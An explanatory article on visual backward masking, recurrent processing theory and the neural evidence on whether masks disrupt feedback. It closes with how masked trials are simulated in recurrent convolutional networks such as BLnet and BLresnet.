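# Simulating visual backward masking and rapid presentation in recurrent vision networks

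## What backward masking, recurrent processing theory and recurrent vision networks are

In visual backward masking, a briefly flashed picture becomes harder to see because a second picture closely follows it. A face shown alone for a fiftieth of a second is easy to recognise, but it may become hard to recognise, or not be seen at all, if another image replaces it within about a tenth of a second. Psychologists call the first picture the target and the second the mask. They have studied the effect for more than a century, partly for its own sake and partly because a mask conveniently cuts short the processing of a picture. *Modeling Spatial and Temporal Aspects of Visual Backward Masking* (Hermens, Luksys and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that about 14% of articles in vision research and psychology either study masking or use it as a tool.

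Trials with and without a mask are physically identical until the mask appears. If the mask changes what the observer sees of the target, the processing that leads to seeing the target must have been unfinished when the mask arrived. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* starts from this inference. People who study consciousness care about masks because the inference implies that the experience of a picture takes time to form and can be interrupted.

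According to the recurrent processing theory of Victor Lamme, of the University of Amsterdam, signals first pass quickly up through the visual areas of the brain, and a person becomes conscious of a picture only when those areas start to exchange signals back and forth. On this theory, the mask leaves the first pass intact but disrupts the exchange. Modellers have built image-recognition networks that have both a forward pass and loops. Because such a network runs over time, a researcher can swap one picture for another partway through the run and measure the effect on its accuracy. Researchers have used these networks to simulate masking, recognition in fast streams of pictures, and the time people take to answer.

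### One masked trial

In a typical trial, the target and mask together last well under a fifth of a second. *Metacontrast masking does not change with different display technologies* (Trußner, Albrecht and Mattler, 2024) illustrates the timing with a target shown from 0 to 20 ms and a mask shown from 20 to 140 ms, after which the screen is empty. The observer then answers a question about the target, such as which of two shapes it was.

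The stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) is the time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask, here 20 ms. It differs from the gap between the two pictures, which runs from the end of the target to the start of the mask and is here zero. With the same 20 ms target and an SOA of 50 ms, the screen would be blank for 30 ms between the pictures. Experimenters often fix the durations of the target and mask and vary only the SOA. Common durations in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* are 16.7 or 20 ms for the target (16.7 ms is one frame on a 60 Hz monitor) and 50 ms to several hundred for the mask.

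Fixing the durations separates the effect of SOA from that of target duration. The first experiment of *Border-ownership reversals determine the strength of metacontrast masking* confounded the two. The mask always followed the target with no gap, so a shorter SOA also meant a shorter target. A second experiment held the target's duration constant.

Timing on the screen also differs slightly from timing in the computer program. On the liquid-crystal monitors that Trußner and colleagues measured, a white pixel took about 10 ms to reach full brightness, whereas a cathode-ray tube produces an almost instantaneous pulse that fades within about 2 ms. This difference could matter because changing the SOA by only 10–20 ms can greatly affect visibility, but Trußner and colleagues found the same masking on both kinds of display.

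Masks differ in where they fall. A pattern mask overlaps the place where the target was. A metacontrast mask surrounds the target without overlapping it, as a ring fits around a disk. Since ring and disk do not stimulate the same cells in the retina, they must interact mainly in the cortex, and a finding reviewed in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* supports this: metacontrast remains strong when one eye receives the target and the other eye the mask, an arrangement in which the two signals can meet only beyond the retina. (A picture that comes before the target and impairs it is a forward mask.)

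The layout of the mask matters as much as its timing. Hermens and colleagues describe experiments in which observers judged the sideways offset between two short vertical lines, one above the other, called a vernier. When a grating of 5 upright elements followed a 20 ms vernier, observers could not see the vernier at all. A grating of 25 elements masked it much less, and observers reported that the vernier shone through. Removing 2 elements from the large grating, which left a gap on each side of the middle 5, restored the strong masking. An account based only on the SOA and the amount of ink in the mask could not predict these results.

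### Masking curves

A masking curve plots recognition or visibility of the target against SOA and has two main shapes. In Type A masking, the target is hardest to see at the shortest SOA and becomes steadily easier to see as SOA increases. In Type B masking, the target is fairly visible at very short SOAs, becomes hard to see at an intermediate SOA, and then recovers, giving a U-shaped curve. *Border-ownership reversals* puts the dip of the Type B curve at roughly 30–100 ms, and *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* puts it at 20–100 ms.

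As a rough rule, pattern masks give Type A curves and metacontrast gives Type B, but either kind of mask can give either curve. The curve depends partly on the energy of the mask relative to the target, where energy is roughly brightness times duration. Ratios up to 1 tend to give Type B curves, and higher ratios tend to give Type A. Trußner and colleagues describe an experiment in which lengthening the mask by 8 ms, which doubled the ratio from 0.5 to 1, turned a Type B curve almost completely into a Type A curve. The shapes of the figures and the individual observer also affect the curve. People who claim that a model reproduces masking therefore need to say which curve it reproduces and under what conditions. Hermens and colleagues noticed that researchers who study masking itself concentrate on metacontrast and Type B curves, while those who use masks as a tool choose pattern masks and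 often assume Type A.

Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) extends the masked trial into a stream of pictures, shown one after another in the same place for a fraction of a second each, while the observer looks for one of them. At ten pictures a second, the SOA between successive pictures is 100 ms, and every picture in the middle of the stream follows one potential mask and precedes another. Masking may not be the only reason observers miss a picture. In the attentional blink, observers who have just detected one target often miss a second that appears within about 300 ms of the first, even though both targets appear among similar distractors.

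### Sensitivity

Percentage correct is a poor measure of what a mask does, because it mixes how well observers can tell the target from its absence with how willing they are to say "yes". Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates the two. The experimenter includes trials without a target and counts hits ("yes" when there was a target) and false alarms ("yes" when there was none). Then

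d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from its middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The formula rests on the assumption that the internal evidence for a target varies from trial to trial along a normal curve, with the same spread whether or not a target is there.

Suppose one observer has 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Her d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious observer says "yes" on only 50% of trials with a target and 2.3% of trials without one. His d′ is also about 2, because z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2. If half of all trials contain a target, she is right 84% of the time and he is right about 74% of the time, although they are equally sensitive. An observer whose hit rate equals the false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0, and experimenters usually want this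 result when they call a target invisible. When the observer has to say which of two shapes appeared, the same formula works with one shape treated as the target.

A d′ above zero shows that information about the target influenced the observer's answers, but not that the observer consciously saw the target. This distinction matters to theories of awareness.

### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme and Roelfsema, in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), started from how long neurons in different areas take to respond to a picture. They described a feedforward sweep, the first pass of signals from lower to higher visual areas. According to Lamme's *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), the sweep takes about 10 ms for each level and has covered the whole brain in 100–150 ms. During the sweep, neurons respond selectively to motion,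 depth, colour or shape, and some to faces, from their first impulses, and the brain begins to prepare possible movements. Lamme holds that all of this is unconscious, however high a level the sweep reaches, so a face-selective neuron may fire without the person seeing a face.

Recurrent processing begins when neurons also influence one another through horizontal connections within an area (lateral recurrence) and feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones (top-down recurrence). These connections allow areas that handle different attributes of the scene to exchange information, and allow the brain to group the parts of an object together. For Lamme, it matters how far the exchange spreads. It may stay within the visual areas (local recurrence), or extend to the frontal and parietal areas that serve attention and control, or to language areas, in which case the person can report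 what they see.

Researchers in this dispute agree that widespread recurrence accompanies conscious experience, but they disagree about local recurrence. Lamme holds that it is also conscious, even when people do not report it. He cites an experiment in which people watched a stream of letters at the centre of a screen and reported white vowels while square figures sometimes appeared in the textured background. When asked about the squares afterwards, half of the people said they had not seen them, yet electrical, magnetic and blood-flow recordings showed recurrent interactions between visual areas in response to the squares. One could conclude that local recurrence is not enough for experience. Lamme answers that reporting depends on attention and memory, and that people may have seen the squares and forgotten them. Supporters of global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the frontal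 and parietal network, call such states preconscious, a category between unconscious and conscious.

Since behaviour cannot settle the matter, Lamme wants neural arguments to count equally. He mainly argues that recurrence keeps connected neurons active at the same time, which is the condition under which the connections between them change. A stimulus that evokes recurrence can therefore leave a lasting trace in the brain, while one that evokes only a sweep cannot. Neurons in the frontal lobe fire impulses like any others, and he finds it hard to see why their involvement should make processing conscious. He then writes, "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing." That is much stronger than the 2000 claim, which was that the sweep is probably incapable of yielding awareness and that recurrence is necessary "in many cases". He adds that he is defending this approach without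 insisting that the definition is ultimately correct.

The theory thus makes two claims of different strength, that recurrence is necessary for seeing and that recurrence among visual areas is sufficient for it. Testing the first requires removing recurrence while leaving the feedforward sweep intact, which Lamme thinks a mask does. According to his table of ways to abolish awareness, backward-masked targets with a d′ of 0 still activate neurons in primary visual cortex (the first cortical stop for signals from the eyes), in higher visual cortex, and even in frontal and motor areas, but only for about as long as the target is on the screen. The delayed activity, which he thinks probably reflects feedback, is missing. Masked targets can also speed up or bias later choices, so the brain still processes them to some extent.

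His figure of 10 ms per level shows how this could happen. At an SOA of 50 ms, if signals from the target and mask travel the same route at the same speed, the target's sweep stays five levels ahead of the mask's. But feedback from a higher area takes time to reach a lower one, which may already be responding to the mask when the feedback arrives. The higher area would then be responding to the target while the lower area responds to the mask. This picture is schematic, and only recordings from real brains can show whether it is right.

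Lamme's table lists other readings of the same data. Some researchers have concluded that awareness has no particular place in the brain, and others that activity has to pass a certain threshold. He also concedes that recurrence always comes with prolonged activity in high-level neurons, and the duration of activity in face-selective cells strongly predicts whether people see a masked face. Perhaps awareness depends on the prolonged activity, and recurrence is only one way of producing it. The shape of the masking curve is another difficulty. If a mask works simply by interrupting recurrence, an earlier mask should make the target harder to see, because it leaves less time for recurrence to develop, and the result should be a Type A curve. A Type B curve, in which the target remains visible when the mask follows almost immediately, needs a further explanation.

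### Recurrent convolutional networks

A convolutional network recognises images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of small filters at every position, so a unit responds strongly where its filter's feature, such as an edge of a certain slant, is present. Later layers combine the features of earlier ones, and a final readout turns the activity into a response, typically one number for each category. In a purely feedforward network, activity travels from image to readout once and then doesn't change unless the image does.

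A recurrent convolutional network adds loops. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte, in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), built all the combinations with two hidden layers: bottom-up connections only (B), bottom-up with lateral (BL), bottom-up with top-down (BT), and all three (BLT). The new activity of a layer is a nonlinear function of the bottom-up input from the layer below, plus the lateral input from the same layer's own activity one step earlier, plus the top-down input from the activity of the layer above one step earlier. As a formula:

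h(t, m) = f[ B·h(t, m−1) + L·h(t−1, m) + T·h(t−1, m+1) + b ]

Here h(t, m) is the activity of layer m at step t, and h(t, 0) is the picture. B, L and T are the bottom-up, lateral and top-down weights, which training adjusts, and b is a constant bias. The function f sets negative values to zero and then scales down each unit's activity according to the activity of nearby features at the same position, so the features compete. Dropping the T term gives a BL network, and dropping the L term gives a BT network.

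One update of this kind is a model step, the network's unit of time. Spoerer and colleagues ran their recurrent networks for four steps. At the first step there is no earlier activity, so the lateral and top-down terms are zero and the network computes what a feedforward network would. The bottom-up term uses the activity of the layer below at the same step, so the image's signal reaches the readout within a single step. This closely parallels Lamme's feedforward sweep, with recurrence following it. But the equation does not specify how long a step lasts in milliseconds, so four steps could stand for 40 ms or 400 ms.

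A toy unit illustrates what the loops add. It receives a bottom-up input of 1 while the picture is on, and it feeds half of its own activity back to itself. Leaving out the competition between features, its activity over four steps is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, although the picture has not changed. If the picture is removed after the second step, the unit's activity falls to 0.75 and then 0.375, while a feedforward unit's would fall to 0 at once. A recurrent network therefore keeps a fading trace of a picture that has gone, and if another picture arrives before the trace fades, the two mix. Without some such trace, a later picture could not disturb one that has already left the screen, unless the readout itself combined activity across steps.

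Training such a network takes one extra idea, because its weights act several times in the course of a run. The programmer unrolls the network: the four steps become four copies of the network in a row, all with the same weights, in which the loops appear as connections from one copy to the next. Spoerer and colleagues gave every copy the same still image, took a readout from each, and added up the errors over all the steps:

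E = −Σₜ Σᵢ [ yᵢ log ŷₜᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷₜᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is 1 if category i is in the picture and 0 if not, and ŷₜᵢ is the probability that the readout gives to category i at step t. Backpropagation through time then works out how much each weight contributed to the total, following the error backwards through the copies as well as down the layers, and adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Since a wrong answer at an early step costs as much as one at a late step, this training favours networks that reach the right answer as soon as possible. For testing, Spoerer and colleagues used the answer at the last step, which was generally the most accurate.

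Their networks had to recognise digits, some of them under debris made of fragments of other digits. Under the heaviest debris, the plain feedforward network got 75.6% of the digits wrong and the full BLT network 9.3%. Part of that gap came from BLT having almost four times as many adjustable weights, so they also tested larger feedforward networks. The best of these, with wider filters, got 29.6% wrong. When the task was to read four or five overlapping digits at once, this network did better than the one with only top-down loops but worse than those with lateral connections. Loops helped on most of these tasks, by an amount that depended on the kind of loop and the task. Spoerer and colleagues noted that these results did not show which network best describes human recognition. They proposed testing this against human data, including reaction times, which a network that runs over several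 time steps can in principle predict.

This training involves no mask, since the image stays the same throughout. To simulate backward masking, a researcher has to change the image partway through a run and compare the network's masking curve with the human one. If the curves agree, it is still unclear whether the network shares the brain's processing stages, with a first pass that survives the mask and a recurrent phase that does not, or produces the same curve some other way. It is also unclear whether the agreement is relevant to awareness, because the network outputs a category label, while Lamme's theory is meant to explain whether someone sees the image.

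## Does a mask interrupt feedback in the brain?

Researchers who simulate masking in recurrent networks usually assume that, in the brain, a mask spares the feedforward sweep and disrupts the recurrent processing that follows. Neuroscientists have tested this assumption with electrodes in monkeys and with scalp recordings and brain scans in people. Most of the results are consistent with it, but many are also consistent with explanations in which feedback plays no special role.

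A mask cannot change the response to the target before its own signals arrive. If those signals travel at the same speed as the target's, they lag behind by the SOA at every level, and almost any theory of masking would leave the response to the target unaffected until then. An intact early response is therefore weak evidence that masks interrupt feedback. Stronger evidence would be a mask that removed a signal that needs feedback but spared a signal in the same neurons that doesn't.

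### Figure-ground signals in monkeys

Lamme's group had found such a pair of signals in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake monkeys. The monkeys looked at a square patch of slanted line segments on a background of segments with the opposite slant. A V1 neuron responds to only a small part of the scene, so its first response should not depend on whether its segments belong to the square or to the background. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, the neurons responded to the slant of the lines about 40 ms after the picture appeared and to the borders of the square about 40 ms later. After another 40 ms or so, their firing distinguished the square from the background, an effect called figure-ground modulation. When the researchers removed higher visual areas, the neurons kept their selectivity for slant and borders but lost the figure-ground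 modulation. That is the main reason for thinking that the modulation depends on feedback.

In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002) had monkeys detect a figure that was followed by a pattern mask at various SOAs. At the SOAs that made the figure invisible, the mask abolished the figure-ground modulation but did not change the initial burst of firing, which carries the features of the scene. *Common-onset masking* adds that the neurons stayed selective for slant, and that the monkeys' detection of the figure, measured by their eye movements, followed the figure-ground modulation more closely than it followed the selectivity for slant.

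The 40 ms phases show why the SOA matters. The mask's signals should also take about 40 ms to reach V1. With an SOA of 50 ms, they arrive at about 90 ms, before the figure-ground modulation begins at about 120 ms. With an SOA of 100 ms, they arrive at about 140 ms, after the modulation has begun. This rough calculation fits the fact that masks lose most of their effect once the SOA exceeds 100 ms.

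Other recordings from V1 show a similar pattern. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews studies in which metacontrast masks reduced firing after about 100 ms but generally did not affect the earlier response. In *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility in backward masking*, Dennis, Edelman-Klapper and colleagues (2025) used a voltage-sensitive dye to record from a patch of cortex while monkeys judged the orientation of a target. At short SOAs the monkeys were slower and less accurate, and the figure-ground modulation was weaker. Dennis and colleagues conclude only that this interference with the modulation "possibly" reduces visibility, since a correlation between the two cannot show which affects the other.

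### Scalp recordings in people

Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007), in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*, adapted the experiment for people. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while participants tried to detect a square that differed from its surroundings only in texture. With the mask, participants performed at chance, so by the usual objective standard they could not see the square. Masked and unmasked squares still both produced strong activity over the sides of the visual brain before 110 ms. According to *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia*, activity appeared at the back of the head between 110 and 140 ms only when there was no mask. That paper also describes a similar experiment by Van Loon and colleagues, in which masking did not affect activity before about 120 ms but weakened it after 150 ms. Only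 the later activity was associated with more accurate answers.

Unlike in the V1 recordings, the early activity here came from areas beyond V1, so the target's signals had evidently moved up the visual system even when people could not see the target. But EEG combines the activity of many neurons, so it cannot show how much detail about the target the early signals carried. Fahrenfort and colleagues claim only that masks work "at least partly" by disrupting feedback, which allows for other effects.

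### Masked objects, with early and late masks

Textured squares are useful for studying figure-ground signals, but most recognition networks classify photographs of objects. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used 24 photographs of everyday objects against natural backgrounds. The mask, a rapid sequence of texture images, began either 17 ms after the object disappeared or 600 ms after, when much of the recurrent processing should have finished. Xie and colleagues recorded EEG from 31 people and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) brain scans from 27. They trained classifiers to tell from the brain activity which of two objects a person had seen. Since they paired masks with objects at random, the classifiers could not identify the object by recognising the mask.

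With either mask, classifiers trained on the EEG data began to do better than chance at about 70 ms, and their accuracy first peaked at around 100 ms. From 110 to 560 ms, accuracy was higher with the late mask, and the gap was largest at 230 ms. Xie and colleagues also trained classifiers on one condition and tested them on the other. From 120 ms onwards, these did much worse than classifiers trained and tested on the same condition, so the early mask had changed the pattern of activity as well as making the object harder to decode. By combining EEG with fMRI, the researchers placed the masking effect at about 100 ms in early visual cortex (V1, V2 and V3), and at about 175 and 300 ms in the lateral occipital complex, a higher visual region that responds to the shapes of objects.

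To find out what kind of information the mask removed, they compared brain activity with AlexNet, a feedforward network whose eight layers respond to progressively more complex features. For each layer, they worked out how similarly it responded to different pictures and compared these similarities with those in brain activity. Early visual cortex matched the second layer best with either mask. The lateral occipital complex matched the fourth layer best with the early mask and the eighth with the late mask, so on this measure recurrence adds more complex features there. The shift was statistically significant (p = 0.039) but not very secure, because the 95% confidence interval for the best-matching layer with the early mask ran from the fourth to the eighth.

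Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an early mask may simply lower the signal-to-noise ratio, in which case the differences would be weak evidence about recurrence. They reply that classifiers still worked well within the early-mask condition and failed mainly when trained on one condition and tested on the other. This answers the simplest form of the objection well, because a classifier trained with the late mask should have recognised a faint copy of the normal activity fairly well. But it does not show that the missing activity was recurrent, since a mask that cut short ordinary feedforward activity would also change the pattern.

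Their timing does not settle the question either. The target's identity became decodable at about 70 ms. Measured from the same starting point, the mask could not have had an effect until about 87 ms plus the time the target spent on the screen, so a difference that begins at 110 ms is close to the earliest possible under any account. Xie and colleagues call it a "key assumption" that the difference between the two masks isolates recurrent processing. They base this assumption on earlier masking studies, so their results depend on it more than they test it. They also define recurrence broadly, to include connections within an area, and say that they cannot separate these from long-range feedback.

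Their early mask also did not make the objects invisible. In the EEG sessions, people chose correctly between two answers on about 79% of trials with the early mask and 88% with the late one. In the scanner, where they had to notice immediate repetitions, their d′ was 2.0 with the early mask and 4.5 with the late one. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how a mask impairs recognition, but only indirect evidence about how a mask makes objects invisible.

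If a mask mainly disrupts late processing, it should do most harm to the recognition of pictures that need a lot of it. In *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014) showed people whole objects and objects visible only as scattered fragments. A mask at about 75 ms impaired recognition of the fragmentary objects but not the whole ones. In separate recordings from electrodes on the brains of 18 epilepsy patients, responses that distinguished between kinds of object appeared about 100 ms later for fragments than for whole objects. Differences in contrast and response strength did not explain the delay. The delay is consistent with a recurrent process that fills in what is missing. However, the same mask would also disrupt a feedforward system that needed longer to gather enough evidence from a poor picture, so the result is stronger evidence for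 slow processing than for feedback.

### Inhibition without feedback

Some researchers attribute masking to inhibition among neurons early in the visual system. Macknik and Livingstone's 1998 recordings are the best-known source of this view, and *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* restates it. Many visual neurons fire when a stimulus appears and again when it disappears, in a second burst called the after-discharge. In their view, a backward mask suppresses the target's after-discharge, while a forward mask suppresses the response to the target's onset.

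The after-discharge account therefore also predicts that the first response to the target survives a backward mask, and the V1 recordings fit it as well as they fit Lamme's theory. The two accounts differ in the timing of the activity that the mask disrupts. The after-discharge follows the end of the target, so lengthening the target from 20 to 100 ms would delay it by about 80 ms, whereas figure-ground modulation starts at a fixed time after the target's onset. Experiments with a single, brief target cannot separate the two accounts, because the target ends almost as soon as it begins.

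The same late losses in V1 have supported opposite conclusions. Breitmeyer notes in *Visual masking* that several early studies had linked the later part of the V1 response to the visibility of a metacontrast target. He at first took this as confirming a feedforward theory, in which fast signals from the mask catch up with slower signals from the target and suppress them. This theory breaks the rule that the mask's signals travel no faster than the target's. Later findings, many of them from Lamme's group, persuaded him that the purely feedforward framework was in serious doubt.

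Even the loss of figure-ground modulation, the best evidence for disrupted feedback, has a feedforward explanation. In *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, Supèr and Romeo simulated layers of spiking neurons with surround inhibition but no feedback. A mask hardly affected the first layer. In the second layer, at short SOAs, firing at the centre of the figure fell from about 240 to 117 spikes a second, while firing to the background rose until it matched the response to the figure. At the shortest SOA, the figure-ground difference had almost gone.

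The simulation proves that feedback is not the only possible source of the effect, but it is harder to reconcile with the experiment in which researchers removed the higher visual areas. Figure-ground modulation did not survive the operation, as it should have if inhibition on the way up to V1 were enough to produce it. Neuroscientists still dispute which pathways carry the signal, but this evidence favours feedback.

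### Responses that stop early, and images that blend

Higher up, in the inferior temporal cortex, where monkeys have neurons that respond to complex objects, the main finding is that masked responses are shorter. Kovács, Vogels and Orban (1995) and Rolls and colleagues did much of this work. A neuron that prefers the target responds normally at first, then stops firing earlier than it would without a mask. These recordings fit the simplest version of the interruption account of masking.

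This is encouraging for Lamme's theory because it suggests that the feedforward sweep reaches the highest visual areas, but it does not explain why the response stops. The neuron may fall silent because its exchange with lower areas has broken down, because those areas have begun to send up signals about the mask, or because neighbouring neurons that prefer the mask inhibit it. Only the first explanation makes feedback essential.

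On the integration account, the target and mask merge into a single degraded image. If the SOA is short enough, even the first 100 ms of the response should be abnormal, because the first signals already reflect the mixture. Cells in the eye add up light over some tens of milliseconds, so part of the mixing can occur before the signal reaches the cortex. *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats* describes the mechanisms of masking as unclear and locates them at stages from the retina to the cortex.

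Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, could compare these accounts in people by recording from small grids of electrodes in the lateral occipital cortex of four neurosurgical patients. The target appeared for 16 ms, and after a variable delay a patchwork of coloured shapes masked it for 250 ms. Two of the five grids responded strongly to the mask. The responses to target and mask formed separate peaks only at delays of at least 83 ms in one of these grids and 132 ms in the other. At shorter delays the peaks gradually merged. The researchers nevertheless favour interruption over integration, because at short delays the mask cut short the responses of neurons selective for particular kinds of picture. They add that they did not design the experiment to test this.

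Their results cast doubt on the assumption that the sweep always survives. At delays of 16–32 ms, a classifier could not identify the target's category from any grid. It began to succeed at 50–66 ms in two grids and at 83–100 ms in a third. If the sweep had carried the category intact into this region, the classifier should have found some trace of it even at the shortest delays. Its failure is not decisive, because even without a mask it could identify such brief pictures from only two of the four grids where the researchers tried it, and they had fewer than ten selective single neurons in each of those two. Still, a modeller cannot cite these recordings as evidence that the sweep survives at an SOA of 20 ms.

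### Competition and the fastest responses

Keysers and Perrett (2002) proposed that the target and mask compete. When the mask arrives, neurons that represent it start to fire while those that represent the target are still active, and the two groups suppress each other. The response to the target should be normal until the mask's signals arrive and should then decline, faster if the mask is strong. The interruption account leads to the same prediction for the early response. In the competition account, however, the mask disrupts processing of the target by adding rival signals, and the loss of feedback need not matter.

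The closest thing to a direct test comes from mice. Gale, Strawder and colleagues (2024), in *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex*, trained mice to report where a target had appeared, and gave people the same task. The mask impaired both, and people's reports of how well they saw the target fell along with their performance. An earlier version of the paper, *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice*, describes the mechanism in more detail. Gale and colleagues fed recorded V1 activity into a fitted model with two accumulators, which kept running totals of evidence for the two possible answers. In the model, the first spike or two from the target could trigger a correct answer, but later spikes from the mask spoiled slower decisions. When the researchers used light to silence the cortical activity evoked by the mask, the mice located the target as well as before.

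The mask therefore interferes through the cortical activity it causes, and a simple accumulator that adds up feedforward evidence is enough to reproduce the behaviour. However, silencing the response to the mask would also protect any feedback about the target, so the experiment cannot rule out Lamme's explanation. Locating a target is also much less demanding than recognising an object.

Response times also support the idea that masks spare the first pass, but they don't show what the mask does afterwards. Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch (2014), in *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*, reasoned that if masks disrupt only the later exchange of signals, eye movements that begin before that exchange should be unaffected. They compared an ordinary backward mask, a mask made of small dots that stay on after the target has gone, and a low-contrast target, which weakens the first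 pass. Masks made people less accurate overall but did not affect the fastest eye movements, as the feedback theory predicts. Gale and colleagues' accumulators predict this too, since a very fast decision is over before the mask's spikes arrive.

### What a modeller may assume

The premise is best supported for pattern masks that follow a textured figure at the SOAs that make the figure invisible, which are under 100 ms. With these masks, the first response in V1 survives in monkeys, and activity beyond V1 survives until about 110 ms in people. The early V1 response also generally survives metacontrast masks, but there is less evidence about later areas. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* cites recordings by Kondo and Komatsu (2000) in which a mask that did not overlap the target significantly reduced responses to it in V4, a middle stage of the visual system. Unless the mask reduced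 only the activity after the first burst, it also weakened the feedforward sweep through V4.

The support is weaker still for photographs of objects, which recognition networks usually receive. Xie and colleagues found no early loss of information about objects, but they used a mask that people could largely see through. None of these studies has shown that the first pass still carries an object's identity when a mask has made the object invisible. At SOAs below about 30 ms, there is no sign of this in the human recordings, and the eye may blend the target and mask before either reaches the cortex. A network that receives the target at one model step and the mask at the next does not blend them, so at these SOAs it gives the target an advantage that it may not have in people.

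A modeller should also avoid assuming that the mask specifically disrupts top-down recurrence. The V1 experiments favour an explanation based on feedback from higher areas, but lateral recurrence could account for Xie and colleagues' results, and the target and mask could compete within a single area. Simulating a mask by switching off a network's top-down connections when the mask is due is therefore risky, because it builds Lamme's explanation into the model. Feeding the network the mask as an image avoids this assumption and lets the modeller measure how much information about the target survives in each layer at each step.

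## Giving a recurrent network a masked trial

A recurrent network that runs for eight steps takes in a picture at each step, so a trial is a list of eight pictures. In ordinary training, all eight are the same photograph. To simulate a masked trial with an SOA of two steps, the modeller puts the target in the first two places and the mask in the other six. The matching trial without a mask has the target in the same two places and usually plain grey in the rest. The modeller runs many targets at several SOAs and compares how often the network recognises them with and without the mask.

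Some of the decisions along the way can create a masking effect or hide one, so they deserve as much attention as the result.

### Networks that can run for long enough

*Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced BLnet, the starting point for several later simulations. Its seven convolutional layers have lateral but not top-down recurrence. It has 28.9 million weights and runs for eight steps. After training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it named the right category for 64.37% of new photographs. The same layers without the lateral connections have 11.0 million weights and reached 58.42%.

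BLnet cannot run for more than eight steps because of how it uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature's activity by a mean and a spread collected during training. This keeps activity in a range where learning works. Activity in a recurrent network tends to grow from step to step, so a common remedy is to keep a separate mean and spread for each step. Spoerer and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge that it makes their network not truly recurrent. It adds only about 60,000 numbers in all, but there are none for a ninth step. Eight steps are too few for a stream of six pictures with several steps each, or for a masked trial in which the modeller wants to follow the target for long after the mask appears.

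Separate statistics for each step probably distort shorter trials too. The statistics for step three come from a network that has already processed the same photograph for two steps. If the mask arrives at step three, the network rescales its first response to the mask as if it had processed the mask for two steps.

Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* by using the statistics of step four at every step. The resulting network, BLnext, has the weights of a BLnet trained on ecoset, a set of photographs in 565 categories, and it ran stably for more than 100 steps. They also removed the softmax, BLnet's last operation, which turns outputs into probabilities and exaggerates the largest of them. Without it, the trace of a picture rose and fell more smoothly from step to step.

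This repair was made after training, so the weights had not been trained to work with a single set of statistics. In a later thesis chapter, *Lateral recurrence supports dynamic object recognition*, Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues found that the switch lowered accuracy on ImageNet. They also retrained BLnet with a better procedure to produce BLnet_v2. It was more accurate than the old version when it kept its separate statistics, but after the switch it was less accurate than the old version and less stable over time. High accuracy on still photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will behave sensibly on a long trial.

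Their new network, BLresnet, has a single set of statistics from the start of training. Its layout comes from ResNet, a feedforward network in which skip connections let a signal bypass some of the computation and rejoin it later. Sörensen and colleagues moved half of the computation in each ResNet block into a lateral loop, without adding weights. They trained two sizes, BLresnet18 and BLresnet34, for eight steps, and both continued to work well beyond the eighth. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies they report.

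| Network | Weights (millions) | Batch-normalisation statistics | Accuracy at first step | Accuracy at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLnet | 28.9 | one set per step | 56.96% | 62.61% |
| BLnet_v2 | 28.9 | one set per step | 59.94% | 69.72% |
| BLresnet18 | 11.7 | shared | 2.91% | 68.18% |
| BLresnet34 | 21.8 | shared | 38.17% | 71.67% |

BLnet scores lower here than in the original work. Sörensen and colleagues attribute the gap to moving the weights between software libraries. The readout may also contribute, since the original 64.37% is for an average over all eight steps.

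For masking, the first-step column matters as much as the last. BLnet already recognises most of the images it will ever recognise at step one, but BLresnet18 recognises almost none, so it would have hardly any information about the target when a mask arrived at step two. A comparison with the brain's first pass makes more sense for BLnet or BLresnet34.

### What follows the target

The modeller has to decide how long the target stays on and what replaces it. Sörensen and colleagues showed BLresnet34 the target for either two or eight steps, followed by a mask or no mask. They wanted to match trials in which people saw a picture for 34 ms, and then either a series of masks or a blank screen for 500 ms.

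In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017), people saw each picture for 25 to 150 ms, and then a noise mask immediately replaced it, so the SOA equalled the duration of the picture. Control trials used the same durations with a grey screen in place of the mask. The effect of the mask at each SOA is the difference between the masked and unmasked curves, so a simulation of this design needs both.

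A grey blank is still an input to a network. BLnet's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so mid-grey is zero, and during the blank its first layer receives only a constant from the picture. Only the lateral connections can then maintain activity from the target. People do well with a blank because a brief flash leaves activity in the eye and brain that outlasts it. The networks do less well, and BLresnet34's estimate of the target improved for only one step after a brief target went off. If a network loses the target even when only a blank follows, its unmasked score is too low, and the simulation understates the mask's effect.

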